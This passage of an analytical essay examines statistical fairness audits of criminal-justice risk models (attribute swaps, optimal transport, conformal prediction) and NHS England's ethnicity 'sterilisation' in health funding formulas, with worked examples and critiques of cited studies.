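The researchers treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm, so the model forecasts far more arrests than occur. It forecast a violent arrest for 28 per cent of White defendants in the test data, while 7.5 per cent of White defendants had one. When the researchers ran Black defendants' records through the same model, it forecast a violent arrest for 41 per cent, while 11 per cent of Black defendants had one.

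Race is not an input, so the 13-point gap comes from the other inputs, and an attribute swap would not reveal it. On average, Black defendants were younger, had more prior arrests for violence and had faced their first adult charge earlier. The model scores them as it would score White defendants with the same records, who are riskier than most.

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, had already tried White-only training on 300,000 arraignments, and they give fuller results. Their model forecast three outcomes and treated all errors as equally bad. Combining the two outcomes without a violent arrest gives these figures:

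| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a violent crime | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Forecast to be arrested for one | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| False alarms, as a share of those with no violent arrest | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, as a share of those forecast to have one | 82.1% | 80.0% |

A model trained on both groups forecast a violent arrest for 12 per cent of each. This apparent improvement is doubtful because 10.1 per cent of White and 10.4 per cent of Black defendants in that model's test data had a violent arrest, while the paper gives 7 and 11 per cent for the full data. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. The records may have been sorted incorrectly by race, in which case the equal forecasts are meaningless.

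Berk and Elzarka then tried to narrow the gap by replacing Black defendants' counts of prior arrests with their square roots. This raised the share of Black defendants forecast to have a violent arrest from 16 to 21 per cent, probably because the model had learned from the original counts. Next they gave violent arrests less weight in training. The forecasts fell to 2.6 per cent of White and 5.1 per cent of Black defendants, which cut the gap from 6.1 points to 2.6. But Black defendants were now twice as likely as White defendants to get such a forecast, up from 1.6 times, and the model missed more than 90 per cent of the violent arrests in both groups.

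### Changing the records as well

Berk and colleagues changed the records with optimal transport, the technique that FlipTest uses to pair people across groups.

1. They took 4,000 Black defendants, about as many as the computer's memory could handle, and moved their records to match the White distribution with as little total change as possible. In their illustration, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 becomes a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.
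2. They trained a random forest for each of the 21 inputs to predict its new value from the original record. The forests make it possible to convert the record of a defendant who was not among the 4,000.
3. They scored the converted records with the model trained on White defendants.

This procedure requires each defendant's race. The model scores the 18-year-old as having one robbery arrest if his file lists him as Black and three if it lists him as White. An attribute swap on the whole procedure would therefore show that being recorded as Black lowers his risk score, just as the swap flagged the insurer that corrected for a taste for red cars. Berk and colleagues accept that this is a form of differential treatment. They think it might survive a constitutional challenge but consider the question unsettled.

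The table compares the forecasts before and after transport. The percentages come from the published counts where the paper gives them.

| | White defendants | Black defendants, before | Black defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest in the data | 7.5% | 11% | 7.5% |
| Forecast to have one | 28.5% | 41% | 30.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of those with no violent arrest | 26.2% | Not published | 28.2% |
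| Missed, as a share of those with a violent arrest | 43.6% | Not published | 44.9% |
| False alarms, as a share of those forecast to have one | 85.1% | Not published | 86.3% |

The first and last columns of this table are very similar because the researchers transported the outcomes along with the inputs. Transport is designed to make one group's data look like the other's, so the error rates had to come out close. It also lowered the share with a violent arrest from 11 to 7.5 per cent, so the arrests in the last column are not what happened to these Black defendants. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate for both groups.

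### Forecasts that allow for doubt

An ordinary forecast is "arrest" whether the chance of arrest is 51 per cent or 90 per cent. Berk and colleagues prefer *conformal prediction sets*, which list every outcome that cannot be ruled out at a chosen level of confidence.

To build the sets, they hold back some White defendants from training. For each one, they measure the distance between the predicted chance of arrest and the outcome, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. Suppose 95 per cent of these distances are 0.6 or less. A new defendant's set then contains every outcome within 0.6 of the predicted chance. If that chance is 0.3, "no arrest" is 0.3 away and "arrest" is 0.7 away, so the set contains only "no arrest". If it is 0.5, both outcomes are 0.5 away, so the set contains both.

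| Outcomes in the set | White defendants | Black defendants, transported directly | Black defendants, converted by the forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

Many of the model's arrest forecasts were evidently unreliable. It forecast an arrest for 28 per cent of White defendants but could rule out the alternative for only 3 per cent.

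The last column matters most in practice, because a court would need the forests to handle new defendants. Four in every 100 Black defendants go from a clear forecast of no violent arrest to no clear forecast. The researchers suggest that magistrates could postpone these decisions until they have more information, but that could keep defendants who are already in custody there longer.

The 95 per cent guarantee is also only an average across defendants. Only 3 per cent of White defendants have a set containing just "violent arrest", so every one of those forecasts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to people like the White defendants whom the researchers held back, so the set for a Black defendant may contain his outcome less than 95 per cent of the time.

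### Which claims are testable

Berk and colleagues distinguish four kinds of equality between groups:

- **Prediction parity:** the model forecasts an arrest for the same share of each group.
- **Classification parity:** among people with the same actual outcome, the model is wrong equally often in each group.
- **Forecasting accuracy parity:** among people with the same forecast, the model is wrong equally often in each group.
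- **Cost ratio parity:** the model trades missed arrests against false alarms at the same rate in each group.

Prediction parity depends only on the forecasts, so anyone with test data can check it. The other three also depend on outcomes. An analyst can calculate them from recorded arrests, and the researchers call fairness measured this way *internal fairness*. But the researchers want to know what would have happened if the police had treated a released Black defendant like a similar White one. They define *external fairness* by those outcomes, which no data set contains.

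Berk and colleagues prove that internal fairness would establish external fairness under two assumptions, both of which they call unrealistic. The first is that the transported record is exactly what the person's record would have been if he were White, so the 18-year-old would have had one robbery arrest, not two or none. The second is that no unrecorded factor affects both a person's record and how the police would treat him after release.

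An analyst can test the claim that Black defendants are scored "as if White" only at the group level, by comparing their mix of forecasts with that of White defendants. Here the two mixes are nearly the same. There is no way to check whether a particular Black defendant gets the forecast he would have had as a White man, or whether that forecast would have been right.

The researchers also argue that their method can help Black defendants as a group without hurting White defendants, whose forecasts stay the same. This argument leaves out the effect on victims. Berk and Elzarka point out that violent crime usually occurs within racial groups, so if courts release more Black defendants who go on to commit violence, the victims will be disproportionately Black.

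### When changes in opposite directions cancel out

A different approach keeps race as an input and changes its value. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models to predict whether people would reoffend after prison, using data from the US National Institute of Justice. Joshi reports 250,000 people, but the paper's tables add up to 25,750. Each model scored people whose records it had not been trained on. Joshi then swapped Black and White in the race input and counted the predictions that changed.

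In the table, "to no" means that the prediction changed from reoffending to not reoffending, and "to yes" means the reverse.

| Model | White people recorded as Black: to no | To yes | Black people recorded as White: to no | To yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 | 15 | 27 | 14 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 | 0 | 0 | 354 |
| Random forest | 136 | 153 | 208 | 184 |
| Boosted trees | 230 | 48 | 84 | 355 |

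Joshi used McNemar's test, which excludes people whose prediction stayed the same, to check whether the changes split about evenly between the two directions. The forest passes the test. An imbalance at least as large as 136 against 153 would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.332), and one at least as large as 208 against 184 about a quarter of the time (p = 0.236).

But the forest's prediction depended on recorded race for 681 people, or 2.6 per cent of the total. Linear discriminant analysis fails the test even though it changed fewer predictions (619). A model that changed 5,000 predictions in each direction would pass.

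The forest predicted that 208 Black people would reoffend, but would have predicted that they would not if it had scored them as White. The balance in the totals doesn't help them, because the opposite change applies to 184 other Black people.

Barach found almost the same share of changed decisions, 2.7 per cent, in data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. In nearly all of these cases, 2.65 per cent of all decisions, the decision had harmed the person. An audit should report both the share of predictions that change and the balance between directions, because they are separate facts.

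Linear discriminant analysis adds or subtracts a fixed amount for race, so changing race can move scores in only one direction. Logistic regression works similarly. Its few mixed changes probably arose because Joshi trained 250 versions of each model, and the small weight on race was positive in some and negative in others. A forest can raise the predicted risk of young Black people, for example, while lowering that of older ones. It can also split on race to fit chance patterns, which would produce changes in both directions.

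Retraining the forest with different random samples would help tell these apart. If different people's predictions change each time, the splits mostly reflect noise. If the same people's predictions change, the auditor should find out what those people have in common. Black and colleagues' FlipTest does this with a "transparency report" on the inputs that differ most between the people whose outcomes change and their counterparts.

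Joshi also compared each person with the most similar person of the other race and concluded that all four models were biased against Black people. This comparison is unconvincing because the forest gave different predictions in 46 per cent of the pairs matching a Black person with a White person, and randomly shuffled pairs would differ about 44 per cent of the time. The matching evidently failed to find people who were similar in the ways that affected the forest's predictions.

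### Matching the summary to the complaint

An objection to a model's use of race can mean several things, and each calls for a different statistic. The last column gives the forest's results for the 14,801 Black people in Joshi's data.

| Complaint | Relevant summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses race against Black people as a group | Mean change, or the net number of changed predictions | 24 fewer predicted to reoffend if recorded as White |
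| Race decides some people's predictions | Share of predictions that change | 392 people, or 2.6% |
| Race matters a great deal for a few people | Largest change in score | Not published |
| Race decided my prediction | That person's own swap difference | Not published |

The third row needs scores, because even a large change in a score leaves the yes-or-no prediction the same unless the score crosses the cut-off. If a magistrate sees the scores, the largest change may matter more than the number of changed predictions.

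### Passing one test and failing another

To find out whether the model's predictions are accurate, an auditor has to compare them with outcomes within each group. Changing a defendant's race in the data does not show this, and neither does comparing prediction sets after transport. The auditor can compare error rates, such as how often the model wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend, and *calibration*, meaning whether people with the same predicted chance of reoffending do so equally often in each group.

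Joshi's forest passed the swap test but failed the tests of equal prediction rates and equal error rates. It predicted that 37.2 per cent of White people and 31.0 per cent of Black people would not reoffend. Recording every Black person as White raised the second figure to only 31.1 per cent, so almost all of the gap comes from other inputs. Among people who did not reoffend, the forest was 8.8 percentage points more likely to be wrong about Black people than about White people.

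The study overstates how certain these gaps are. It reports a test statistic of 112 for the gap in predictions, while a test on 25,750 people would give about 11, which is still far beyond what chance would produce.

The boosted trees did the reverse on two of the tests, failing the swap test but showing no statistically significant problem with calibration (p = 0.089). To see how this can happen, suppose there are equal numbers of White and Black people with two prior arrests, and 40 per cent of the White people and 30 per cent of the Black people reoffend, perhaps because police had arrested Black people for less serious conduct.

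- A model without race gives everyone 35 per cent. It passes the swap test but is 5 points too high for Black people and 5 points too low for White people.
- A model with race gives White people 40 per cent and Black people 30 per cent. It is calibrated, but changing a Black person's race to White raises the prediction by 10 points.

Joshi's boosted trees also tended to predict more reoffending when Black people were recorded as White. Joshi suggests this may be reverse discrimination, but it could also be a correction of this kind.

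A model can pass both the swap test and the calibration test and still have unequal error rates. Suppose a model does not use race, and that among both Black and White people, 60 per cent of those it rates high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those it rates low risk do. It rates 50 of 100 Black people and 20 of 100 White people as high risk. It therefore gives a high-risk rating to 20 of the 60 Black people who do not reoffend (33 per cent) and 8 of the 72 White people who do not (11 per cent).

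Conflicts like this are hard to avoid. According to *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), except in highly constrained, unrealistic conditions, a tool can meet only one of these three criteria: equal shares of high-risk predictions across groups, equal error rates across groups, and calibration. A tool can rank people well and still be miscalibrated. The National Institute of Justice reports that PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons, has relatively high predictive accuracy for every racial and ethnic group, yet some of its scales overpredict reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

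Counterfactual fairness, the standard that lets other inputs change along with race, can coincide with any of the three group fairness measures. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that which one it matches depends on what is wrong with the data. In the paper's causal graphs, counterfactual fairness amounts to equal shares of favourable predictions if the problem is measurement error, to equal error rates if the outcome affected who entered the data, and to calibration if the predictors affected who entered the data. If the main problem with criminal records is that they mismeasure behaviour, this supports Berk's choice of prediction parity.

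### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that error rates based on arrests exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. They trained models on COMPAS data and chose one that classified Black people and others as low risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy was 31 per cent lower than the most accurate model's for Black people and 4.5 per cent lower for everyone else.

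They then checked both models against later records of reoffending. Judging from their discussion, they seem to use "positive" here to mean a low-risk rating, although they define it the other way earlier. If so, the number of Black people wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these records count arrests, not crimes, and that police arrest Black people more readily. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore in predicting whom the police would arrest rather than who would commit a crime. This is a good reason not to count all 143 additional errors as harm to public safety, but some of the people misclassified probably did commit new crimes. Equalising the ratings may also remove more than the part of the gap that policing created.

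The argument weakens the case against Joshi's forest, whose error rates depend on recorded reoffending. It weakens the swap result less, because that result compares two predictions and needs no outcomes. It also supports prediction parity as a target, for much the same reason that Berk and colleagues chose it. But Berk and colleagues disagree about how much of the difference in arrests policing explains. They point to recent rises in homicides and shootings, in which most victims and perpetrators were Black, as a difference that biased policing did not create. If they are right, equal forecasts of violent arrest would understate the danger from some Black defendants, and a court relying on them would release more people who go on to hurt someone.

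## English health funding: setting ethnicity to the reference group inside the formula

An attribute swap is normally used to test a model, but NHS England, which shares out the health service's budget, uses one to correct its funding formulas. The formulas estimate people's need for care from how much care similar people used in the past. For some minority groups, the estimate is lower than for White British people with the same recorded characteristics. NHS England takes this as a sign that members of those groups have trouble getting care, so it calculates their need as if they were White British.

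### From past use to local budgets

Much of the money goes to integrated care boards, the local bodies that plan and pay for health services. Barr, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation*, count seven funding formulas, which cover about 66 per cent of NHS spending on health care in England. In the boards' core funding for 2026/27, hospital care has a weight of 60 per cent and mental health 14 per cent, according to NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025). Both formulas follow the same steps:

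1. Fit a regression that predicts patients' costs in one year from earlier information about them. Some of this information concerns need, such as age, diagnoses, household type, ethnicity and local deprivation. The rest concerns supply, such as the distance to services.
2. Set the supply variables to the national average for everyone.
3. Predict each person's cost again and add up the results for each area.
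4. Give each area a target share of the budget equal to its share of the total predicted cost, after adjusting for unmet need and local prices.

The second step keeps areas from losing money because their services are hard to reach. In NHS England's *Mental Health Allocations Formula* (2019), every extra ten minutes' drive to the nearest mental health trust lowers a person's annual cost by £3.30. Living far from a clinic does not make people healthier, so NHS England removes the difference.

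The formula sets ethnicity to the reference group when belonging to an ethnic group lowers predicted cost. Suppose the members of one group cost £40 a year less than otherwise similar White British people, the reference group, so the group's coefficient is −£40. In an area where 30 per cent of people belong to the group, this lowers average predicted need by 0.30 × £40 = £12 a head. Replacing the −£40 with zero, which health economists call *sterilisation*, restores the £12.

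The area may gain less than £12, because the national budget is fixed, like the number of investigations in Rotterdam. A country with two areas of equal size might have £194 a head to spend. Before the correction, each area receives its predicted need, which is £188 a head in the first area, where 30 per cent belong to the group, and £200 in the second, where nobody does. Afterwards both have a predicted need of £200, so both receive £194, and the first area gains £6 a head while the second loses £6. If the first area were a small part of a large country, it would gain nearly the full £12.

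### Estimating with ethnicity and predicting without it

Leaving ethnicity out of the regression doesn't remove its influence, because its proxies absorb its effect. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor explained this problem in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), using the example of predicting which unemployed workers will use up their benefits. They proposed including the protected attribute when estimating the model, so that the other inputs get their own proper weights, and then giving everyone the same value of the attribute when making predictions.

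Suppose minority patients cost £160 a year and all others cost £200, wherever they live. Two districts, North and South, are the same size, and the minority makes up 80 per cent of North and 20 per cent of South. The table shows the predicted cost of each kind of patient under three methods.

| Method | Minority, North | Others, North | Minority, South | Others, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ethnicity | £160 | £200 | £160 | £200 |
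| Leave ethnicity out | £168 | £168 | £192 | £192 |
| Estimate with ethnicity, then hold it fixed | £200 | £200 | £200 | £200 |

Without ethnicity, the regression attributes the minority's lower costs to living in the North. Two neighbours now get the same prediction, but the districts' averages are still £168 and £192, as they were when the model used ethnicity. Dropping ethnicity would therefore not have changed the allocations here under a formula that gives money to areas rather than to people. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the £24 gap, because district has no effect in the regression that includes ethnicity.

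Anselmi, Everton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating local need for mental healthcare to inform fair resource allocation*, describe the same mechanism in the formula they built for the NHS. The sterilised ethnic variables do not affect budgets directly, but including them changes the coefficients of correlated variables.

Pope and Sydnor suggested using the population average as the common value. NHS England's guide for 2026/27 describes using both the average and the reference group's value. Its equality analysis says that groups with a lower estimated need get the White British value, while its description of the mental health formula says that the variables are set to their average for England. The choice makes little difference in a regression. Based on the published coefficients and each group's share of the adult population, using the average instead of the White British value lowers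 everyone's predicted mental health cost by about £2.90. If an area's predicted cost is £100 a head using the average, and the national figure is £80, its need is 1.25 times the average. Switching to the White British value adds £2.90 to both figures and lowers the ratio to 1.24.

A bigger difference from Pope and Sydnor's approach is that the NHS holds ethnicity fixed only for groups with negative coefficients, whereas Pope and Sydnor wanted to stop the protected attribute from affecting anyone's prediction. In the NHS formulas, belonging to a group with higher costs still raises predicted need, so swapping ethnicity in the finished formula would leave predicted need unchanged for some minorities and change it a lot for others.

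### Which costs count as need

The mental health formula dates from 2019 and is based on care provided in 2015/16, but NHS England still uses it for 2026/27. The average annual cost per adult was £81, counting the 96 per cent of adults who used none of the services. The table shows how much each group's annual cost differs from that of otherwise similar White British people.

| Higher cost, kept in the formula | Difference | Lower cost, sterilised | Difference |
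|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black Caribbean | +£140 | Chinese | −£49 |
| Caribbean | +£134 | Any other White background | −£25 |
| Any other Black background | +£125 | Bangladeshi | −£23 |
| White and Asian | +£80 | Indian | −£22 |
| White and Black African | +£54 | Any other ethnic group | −£19 |
| Irish | +£34 | Pakistani | −£15 |
| African | +£30 | Any other Asian background | −£7 |
| Any other mixed background | +£18 | | |

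Anselmi and colleagues say that every other ethnic group costs at least £34 more than White British people, but the NHS's own table contradicts this.

NHS England attributed the negative figures to barriers to care because it had no evidence that these groups needed less. It accepted the positive figures as need. The first choice is a defensible way to handle doubt, because if it is wrong, some areas get a little more than they should, whereas the opposite mistake would cut budgets where people already struggle to get treatment. But having no evidence of lower need doesn't show that need is unmet. "Any other White background" is the largest of the groups set to the reference value and accounts for about 45 per cent of the money the correction adds back. In 2015 it included many recent migrants from the rest of Europe, who may have been healthier than average or gone home for treatment.

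NHS England did not apply the same reasoning to students. Patients at practices with many students cost £28 less than similar patients elsewhere, a larger gap than for six of the seven sterilised groups. NHS England took this to mean that these patients needed less care, and kept the coefficient. The lower cost might equally arise because students use university counselling services or struggle to register with a doctor each time they move.

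The positive figures are just as hard to interpret. A day on an intensive psychiatric ward costs £752 in the formula, as much as eight sessions of talking therapy at £94 each. English hospitals detain Black people under the Mental Health Act at several times the rate for White people. If members of a group get little help until they reach a crisis, their costs will be high because their earlier needs went unmet. Giving more money to the areas where they live may still be right, but the £134 doesn't measure how much more care Caribbean patients need.

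Relying on the coefficient's sign also means the correction stops at the White British level. Suppose two groups each need £30 more care per person than White British people. One group goes without £40 of the care it needs, so its coefficient is −£10. The other goes without £25, so its coefficient is +£5. Sterilisation raises the first coefficient to zero, which is still £30 too low, and leaves the second at +£5, which is £25 too low. The NHS would recognise unmet need only in the first group, and only £10 of the £40.

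### Evidence that could separate need from use

Barr and colleagues define a person's need as the expected cost of all the standard NHS services that would benefit them. Unmet need is the part of this that the NHS does not provide. People can also use care that does not benefit them, so their costs can overstate their need as well as understate it. If diabetic patients typically use too little care and cancer patients too much, the regression will give diabetes too small a weight and cancer too large a one. Barr and colleagues point out that the NHS has no systematic way to identify groups that consistently use too little care.

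One way to look for unmet need is to compare the number of people who have a condition with the number diagnosed with it. Barr and colleagues did this using records of people who died of a disease that doctors had never diagnosed, or had diagnosed less than a year before death. They also used national surveys that test blood pressure and blood sugar or ask about mental health, and also ask whether a doctor has diagnosed a condition. The table shows the estimated share of cases without a diagnosis in the areas with the youngest populations.

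| Condition | Deaths: least deprived areas | Deaths: most deprived areas | Surveys: least deprived areas | Surveys: most deprived areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Depression or anxiety | 38% | 25% | 57% | 62% |

The two sources differ on whether deprived areas have more or less undiagnosed illness. Using the estimates from deaths for 11 conditions together would raise one area's budget by 7 per cent and cut another's by 8 per cent, and the most deprived areas would tend to lose money. Barr and colleagues conclude that this adjustment isn't ready for use. Both sets of estimates also group people by age, sex, deprivation and region but not ethnicity, so they could not show whether the −£22 for Indian patients reflects good health or poor access, even if they matched.

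Another approach, used by Barr and colleagues, is to rank areas by how closely spending follows need, remove the lowest-ranked and estimate the formula again from the rest. Removing a quarter of the areas from the mental health formula raised estimated need in the most deprived places by about 4 to 6 per cent. They recommended removing 10 to 25 per cent of areas in the 2025/26 funding round, but the hospital and mental health formulas for 2026/27 do not include the change.

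The same method could test the ethnic coefficients. If the gap for a group shrank in the better-performing areas, that would be evidence that its members have trouble getting care elsewhere. A gap that stayed the same everywhere could reflect either lower need or a nationwide barrier. The ranking also depends on the formula's estimates of need. Barr and colleagues reply that these only have to put people within an area in the right order. That may hold in general, but is least likely to for a group whose need the formula underestimates.

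Barr and colleagues also used hospital records of 57 million people from 2010 to 2018, about 11 per cent of whom had lived in more than one area. If the same person uses more care after moving, the difference probably comes from the supply of services in the new area. Comparing each person with themselves is a good way to separate supply from need, but it cannot explain an ethnic gap, because a person's ethnicity stays the same when they move. If members of a group avoid hospitals wherever they live, perhaps because of past mistreatment, this method would count their low use as low need.

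The most direct evidence would come from a survey that measured symptoms, recorded ethnicity and linked the answers to NHS records. Analysts could then compare the costs of equally ill people of different ethnicities, and so check both the +£134 for Caribbean patients and the −£22 for Indian patients. Barr and colleagues call for more linked data of this kind, though mainly to estimate how many people lack a diagnosis.

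### What sterilisation leaves in place

Setting a coefficient to zero removes only the direct effect of ethnicity. The hospital formula also predicts costs from diagnoses that hospitals recorded in the previous two years. A group that uses hospitals less will have fewer recorded diagnoses, so its predicted need will be too low even after sterilisation.

Suppose 10 per cent of people in every group have a condition that adds £500 to predicted cost. Hospitals have recorded it for all the White British people who have it, but for only 60 per cent of those in a minority group who have it. The condition then adds £50 a head to predicted need for White British people and £30 for the minority. Changing the minority's ethnicity to White British in the formula leaves this £20 gap unchanged. Barr and colleagues suggest giving each recorded case more weight where many cases go undiagnosed. If doctors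 have diagnosed only 80 per cent of cases, each recorded case would count for £500 / 0.8 = £625.

Records from family doctors would also help. In data on 12.8 million patients, Barr and colleagues found that 78 per cent of diagnoses appeared only in those records. The NHS does not yet have a linked national set of these records that it could use for the formula.

NHS England could identify ethnicity for only 61 per cent of patients when it built the hospital formula, and for about 70 per cent in the mental health formula. It took the information from health service records, so the gaps are largest among people who had not used services. For them, it substituted the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. This can undercount the minority residents who use no services, whom the correction is meant to help. For example, suppose a neighbourhood has 300 minority and 700 White British residents,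 and 150 of the minority and 210 of the White British residents have used no services. The formula treats 30 per cent of these 360 people, or 108, as belonging to the minority. It therefore counts 42 minority residents as White British and underestimates the gap in use between the two groups.

NHS England accepts that its formulas miss some unmet need. It distributes 10.2 per cent of core funding according to avoidable deaths, which are those that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. Its expert advisers could not recommend an evidence-based percentage. Barr and colleagues found no sign that unmet need follows the same pattern as avoidable deaths. They would keep the adjustment, but as a way to reduce health inequalities.

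Avoidable deaths are a particularly poor guide to mental illness. NHS England's *Report on ACRA review of the health inequalities and unmet need adjustment* (2022) defines an alternative, the gap in mental health need, as a standardised score for how common mental health problems are minus the score on the need index. But NHS England says in its guide for 2026/27 that it has not yet found a suitable replacement.

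### The same correction in a forest

The NHS formulas are regressions with one coefficient for each ethnic group. Every member of a group therefore has the same swap difference, which is the group's coefficient with its sign reversed. A random forest has no such coefficients, so an analyst would have to run an attribute swap on the chosen groups and use the new scores.

This may not remove the effect of the proxies. Pope and Sydnor's method depends on the model attributing the lower costs to ethnicity, and a forest often splits on a proxy instead. In the example of the two districts, suppose half of the trees split only on district and the other half only on ethnicity. After the swap, the district trees still predict £168 for the North and £192 for the South, while the ethnicity trees predict £200 for everyone. The forest's average predictions are £184 for the North and £196 for the South,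 so half of the £24 gap remains.

The analyst could avoid this by estimating the ethnic gap separately, adding £40 to the past costs of minority patients, and training the forest to predict the corrected costs without using ethnicity. All the costs in the example would then be £200, so the forest would have no gap to learn. But this works only if the gap is about the same for all minority patients.

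When the gap varies, the analyst has to decide whose scores to change. Suppose a forest predicts that minority patients under 40 cost £60 less than similar White British patients, while those over 40 cost £20 more, and that each age group makes up half of the minority. There are at least two ways to apply the NHS's reasoning:

- **Decide for the whole group.** The average gap is −£20, so the analyst changes everyone to White British. Younger members gain £60 and older members lose £20, an average gain of £20.
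- **Decide for each person.** The analyst keeps whichever of the two scores is higher. Younger members gain £60 and older members keep their present score, an average gain of £30.

In an area where 30 per cent of people belong to the minority, the first rule adds £6 a head to predicted need and the second adds £9. Errors alone can raise predicted need under the second rule, though it may look more generous to people with unmet need. If there were no real gap and the forest's estimates were £10 too high for half of the group and £10 too low for the rest, keeping the higher score would still add an average of £5 per member of the group.

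A regression does not settle this question either. It gives the whole group one number, which hides the variation, unless the analyst allows the effect of ethnicity to differ by age.

### When the label is wrong

Sterilised formulas predict costs less accurately than the originals. In the two-district example, the corrected model predicts £200 for minority patients who cost £160. That is an improvement only if cost is a poor measure of need, and no test against past costs can show whether it is.

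The best-known case of this problem comes from the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that a large hospital used to choose patients for an extra-care programme for people with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs without using race, so an attribute swap would not have changed anyone's prediction.

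The cost predictions were also about equally well calibrated for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. The researchers attributed this to obstacles to care, such as poverty and distrust, and to differences in how doctors treated patients. The software predicted lower costs for Black patients and therefore ranked them below equally sick White patients.

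Pope and Sydnor's method might have corrected part of this. A regression that included race would probably have given Black patients a negative coefficient, and the developers could have held race fixed when scoring, as the NHS does with ethnicity. However, the software also used past costs and diagnoses from insurance claims, which would still have understated the needs of patients who had gone without care.

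The researchers instead changed the label the model was trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those ranked in the top 3 per cent when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent when it used the same inputs to predict the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the software's manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84 per cent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to show that the software did not discriminate.

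Arrests can mislead in the same way when used to measure crime. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit an offence, and the police arrest 5 of those 20 in one group and 10 in the other. If the police were just as uneven in the past, a model that omits race can still use prior arrests to predict twice the risk for the second group. Its forecasts will match the recorded arrests, and changing anyone's race will not change the forecasts.

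To find this kind of error, an auditor needs a second measure of the outcome that does not share the label's fault. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, as well as diagnoses. Diagnoses alone would not have been enough if doctors had also missed more illness in Black patients. Missed diagnoses are a serious problem in England too. Barr and colleagues estimate that between 32 and 41 per cent of the cost of treating 11 common conditions, depending on the area, relates to people without a diagnosis.
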